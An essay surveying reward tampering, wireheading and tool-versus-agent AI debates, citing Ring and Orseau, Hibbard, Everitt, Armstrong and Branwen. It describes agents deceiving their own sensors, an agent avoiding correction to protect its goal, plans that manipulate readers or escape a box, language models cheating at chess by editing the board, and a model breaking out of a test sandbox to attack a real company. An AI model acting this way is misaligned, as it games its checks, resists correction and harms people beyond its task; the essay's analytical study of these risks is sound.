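In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out what an ideal learning agent would do if it could control its own senses. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. Every observation passes through the box, and each of the agent's actions includes a small program for the box to run on the next observation. At the start, the box changes nothing. The agents they studied are closely related to AIXI, the theoretical agent a commenter had mentioned under the post, and differ from one another mainly in what gives them utility.

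The first is a reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is a reward between 0 and 1 included in each observation. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the box existing, and *r* the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*), since the reward is at most 1 if there is no box. Using the box is therefore the better choice once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). For example, an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box will use it once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

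A goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations match a goal, and gets more the sooner this happens, so it uses the box when faking the right observations takes fewer steps than reaching the goal. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for guessing its next observation correctly, so it uses the box to produce a predictable sequence. Both agents stop observing the world accurately, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can replace only the reward and keep its other observations intact.

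Only the fourth agent behaves as its designers intended. It gets utility for learning about its environment, and it can learn nothing from the box's output about the more complicated world behind the box, so it does not keep using the box.

Ring and Orseau offered these results as arguments, not complete proofs, and nobody could run such agents on a real computer. Still, three of the four agents do what private_messaging predicted. The knowledge-seeker does not, even though its utility is also a number computed from its own history. Whether an agent cheats therefore depends on how the number is calculated, not just on whether it is inside the agent.

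### Scoring the board instead of the picture

The chess program from the earlier forum discussion, which has a button that replaces its camera feed with a picture of a won game, can follow either of two rules. Let *U*₁ be its scoring function now and *U*₂ whatever scoring function it will contain after carrying out a plan. Let *o*₂ be the picture it will receive afterwards and *s*₂ the position that will really be on the board. The rules are

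choose the plan with the largest expected *U*₂(*o*₂), or

choose the plan with the largest expected *U*₁(*s*₂).

Suppose the program scores 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, estimates a 60% chance of winning if it plays on, and loses if it spends its time on something else.

| Plan | Score under the first rule | Score under the second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Play on | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Press the button | 1 | 0 |
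| Rewrite the scoring function so that every picture scores 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second rule differs from the first in two ways, and each difference blocks one way of cheating. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats the two ways of cheating separately. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent at time *k* maximizes the sum of *R*(*Sₜ*; Θₜ) over future times *t*, where *Sₜ* is the state of the world and Θₜ is the reward function at that time, so it can gain by changing Θₜ. The remedy is to maximize the sum of *R*(*Sₜ*; Θₖ), which scores every predicted future with the agent's current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by corrupting the future function. To counter faked inputs, the paper recommends Hibbard's idea of calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of directly from its sensor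 readings.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had the agent first infer a model *q* of its environment from *h*, its history of actions and observations, and then calculate

*u*(*h*) = the sum over *z* of *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*_q(*h*, *z*).

Here *z* is one possible history of the things the model describes, including things the agent cannot observe directly. The agent scores each history and weights the score by the history's probability.

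In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the agent gets 1 point whenever its last action matches a switch. It can normally see the switch, but it can also overwrite its own view of it. The switch can change only at every fourth step. An agent that keeps watching is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.875 points per step. An agent that fakes its view has to guess every time and averages 0.5. The agent therefore leaves its view intact, because its score depends on the actual switch and it needs accurate information to match the switch.

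This is a direct counterexample to the claim that a program which maximizes an internal number must end up deceiving itself, because the number in Hibbard's formula is as internal as private_messaging's counter. Hibbard acknowledged that he gave two examples and no general proof, and that an agent that can already predict its environment perfectly gains nothing from looking at it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that defining a utility function on states of the world doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid self-deception either, because the state of the world includes the agent's own delusion and some functions reward it. The function has to depend only on the part of the world that the designers care about.

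The remedy can also make an agent protect its goal, as forum members feared a paperclip maximizer would. Everitt and colleagues described a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its makers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and the agent can also change the function itself by walking onto certain tiles. The ordinary agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that scores the future with its present function, and foresees that a corrected function would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. It protects its goal even though that goal is only a few numbers in a program. Of the three, only an agent that plans as if its function would never change lets the user correct it, and it then gathers diamonds.

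### Finding the paperclips in a learned model

Chess suits the second rule because programmers know the whole environment and can build the model into the program. Hibbard treated such environments as a separate class. In the physical world, the agent has to learn its model, so designers don't know what the model will contain when they write the utility function. He proposed that they supply specifications, such as descriptions or images, for the agent to match against structures in the learned model. His example was a utility of 1 when "John Smith is healthy". The agent has to find John Smith in its model, then his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking.

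A goal that refers to the wrong things in the world may be worse than one that refers to nothing in it. In the forum's separate discussion about wireheading, one participant argued that an AI's map of the world can show an event separately from the AI's own record of that event, so a goal can refer to the event itself. The objector agreed that such a map was possible but replied that a vast number of different worlds would still correspond to the same point on it, including worlds without any paperclips. An AI whose model describes a paperclip as a bent piece of shiny wire of a certain length would count many things that can't hold paper together as paperclips.

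Keeping the goal's definition intact as the model changes is also difficult. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a model is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2, and stores this as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the first number would then favour the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. The agent can prevent this by keeping its model fixed, which would interfere with learning, or by translating the reward function each time the model changes. The parents in private_messaging's example faced a version of this problem when they had to decide whether an uploaded copy was still their child.

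Training can partly avoid this problem. A commenter on the chess example pointed out that a neural network would learn to allow for the button if its trainers rewarded it for actually winning games. This works because the trainers know who won. Nobody could check all the paperclips in the universe in the same way, and another commenter in that discussion doubted that anyone could make an AI reliably maximize real paperclips, even with infinite computing power.

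Everitt and colleagues also assumed that an agent affects the world only through its chosen actions, and that its reward function is otherwise isolated from the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that this is unrealistic because an agent that is part of its environment has no well-defined input and output channels. So private_messaging was right that nobody had solved the problem of aiming a program at real paperclips, but wrong to think that, until someone did, a general program could only deceive itself. It could also pursue a badly defined goal without deceiving itself.

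### Plans that people read

The second claim concerns safety, and Ring and Orseau's paper gives a reason to doubt it. They also consider a reinforcement-learning agent whose environment can rewrite its code. In a simplified case, where the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that receives no reward, the best strategy is the same as for an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. An agent with a perfect fake reward can still lose that reward if its code is changed. A paperclip tool that overwrote its counter and kept planning for future counts would have a reason to stop its engineers from resetting it, though a tool that only had to reach a high count once would not.

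Most of the debate was about tools that do not cheat and whose plans people read. Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, not a design. He said Karnofsky's pseudocode left four parts unexplained: the part that interprets the user's request, the world model, the planner, and the function that reports the result. The planner cannot examine every possible action, so its answer depends both on which plans its search finds easily and on how it scores them. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. To outdo them, a planner would have to do original research and write its own code.

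Reporting a plan to users is also difficult. If the planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users cannot check for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. They might then require plans that people can understand, which would give the program something new to maximize: how understandable a plan is to its reader. Yudkowsky repeated a commenter's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. The answer was accurate because the patient believed it. If the program is scored on the final outcome rather than on accuracy, a false answer may score higher.

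This problem applies to private_messaging's distinction as well as Karnofsky's. The solver uses its model of the patient to calculate a score for how well the patient understands an answer, or for how healthy the patient will be. It can find that a misleading answer scores highest without having any real-world intentionality, but only if its model includes the reader, which a route planner's map doesn't.

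Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* develops the same worry. A real plan would read something like "fund that research lab, send this email to this politician" rather than "kill all humans", and people could judge it only by the program's own summary. If a good summary is one that people will later agree was good, a plan that alters their minds would pass. Armstrong also noticed that if people can stop a plan halfway, a plan to kill people one after another would score badly, because its users would give up after the first few deaths. Plans would score well if nobody wanted to stop them, or if nobody could stop them by the time they wanted to.

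One commenter objected that Armstrong had assumed a program whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Another described a machine that receives only a set of axioms and a statement to prove, and returns to its initial state after each problem. It could be extremely capable without knowing that humans exist. A third replied that such a machine would become more useful, and more dangerous, as its owners gave it facts about physics and then about people. This reply seems right that the danger grows with what the machine's model covers, whatever its goal refers to.

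Armstrong's second post, *Tools want to become agents*, argues that the AI itself is often the most powerful resource available for a plan, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The plan need not mention this. It could involve copying the software into another system, or getting people to keep coming back for advice and always follow it. A commenter answered that an instruction to make a million paperclips and stop rules out an agent that never stops. Another participant pointed out that a program can suggest a plan and stop, while the plan itself creates an agent.

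This argument is aimed at Karnofsky's distinction, since it describes how a program that shows plans becomes one that carries them out. By private_messaging's standard, this change is not fundamental, because the new agent could be the same solver with motors attached. But the argument does weaken the claim that a boxed solver is nothing like a caged animal, because the highest-scoring plan may include leaving the box.

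### Why people remove the check

Tools may also become agents because their owners prefer it. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools in two ways, the first of which is economic. If a human causes half the delay in each of a trading system's decisions, better software can at most double the system's speed. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, people at first helped by choosing among the program's moves. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost through human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People who supervise a good system also lose the skill to correct it, and they check it less as they come to trust it.

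Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A program learns more from the same effort if it can choose which data to collect, which parts of an input to examine and how long to work on a problem. An agent can also do whatever a tool does, by answering and taking no other action.

Branwen's economic argument is persuasive, and it is a good reply to Karnofsky's hope that tools would be the natural form for advanced AI. It doesn't affect private_messaging's distinction, because private_messaging had already allowed for tools that act without a person in between. But the argument still matters for safety, because a person who reads each plan is the last safeguard against an AI acting on a badly defined goal.

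### Models that game their tests

In early 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, set language models to play chess against Stockfish, a powerful chess engine. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that some of them cheated, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which used Stockfish itself to win. *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* reports that models also sometimes replaced their opponent, or edited the text recording the position to give themselves a winning one. Stockfish resigned if its evaluation put it behind by the equivalent of five pawns, and the models took advantage of this. When the researchers asked models how they would beat such an engine, one answered, "Patch the game script to force a win".

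The edited position resembles the picture behind the chess program's button, except that the game existed only as that line of text, so a model that changed the text really did change the board. A program that followed the second rule would not reject this plan, since the predicted position is a win. The fault lies in the goal, which does not require the win to come from legal moves. Everitt and colleagues distinguished this kind of failure from tampering and said that their remedies do not solve it. The study also cannot show what the models were maximizing, if anything, because nobody wrote a counter or a solver into them.

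In a later case, a model did harm outside its test. *The OpenAI Hack Was a Mini Paperclip Maximizer* quotes OpenAI's incident report on a model instructed to solve a hacking benchmark "at any cost". The model used a previously unknown security flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and reach the open internet. It then used stolen credentials and more unknown flaws to attack a real company, in order to pass the test. The instruction may have encouraged this, and a single incident cannot show how often models behave this way. But the benchmark result the model was pursuing is a clear example of a number that stands in for something else.
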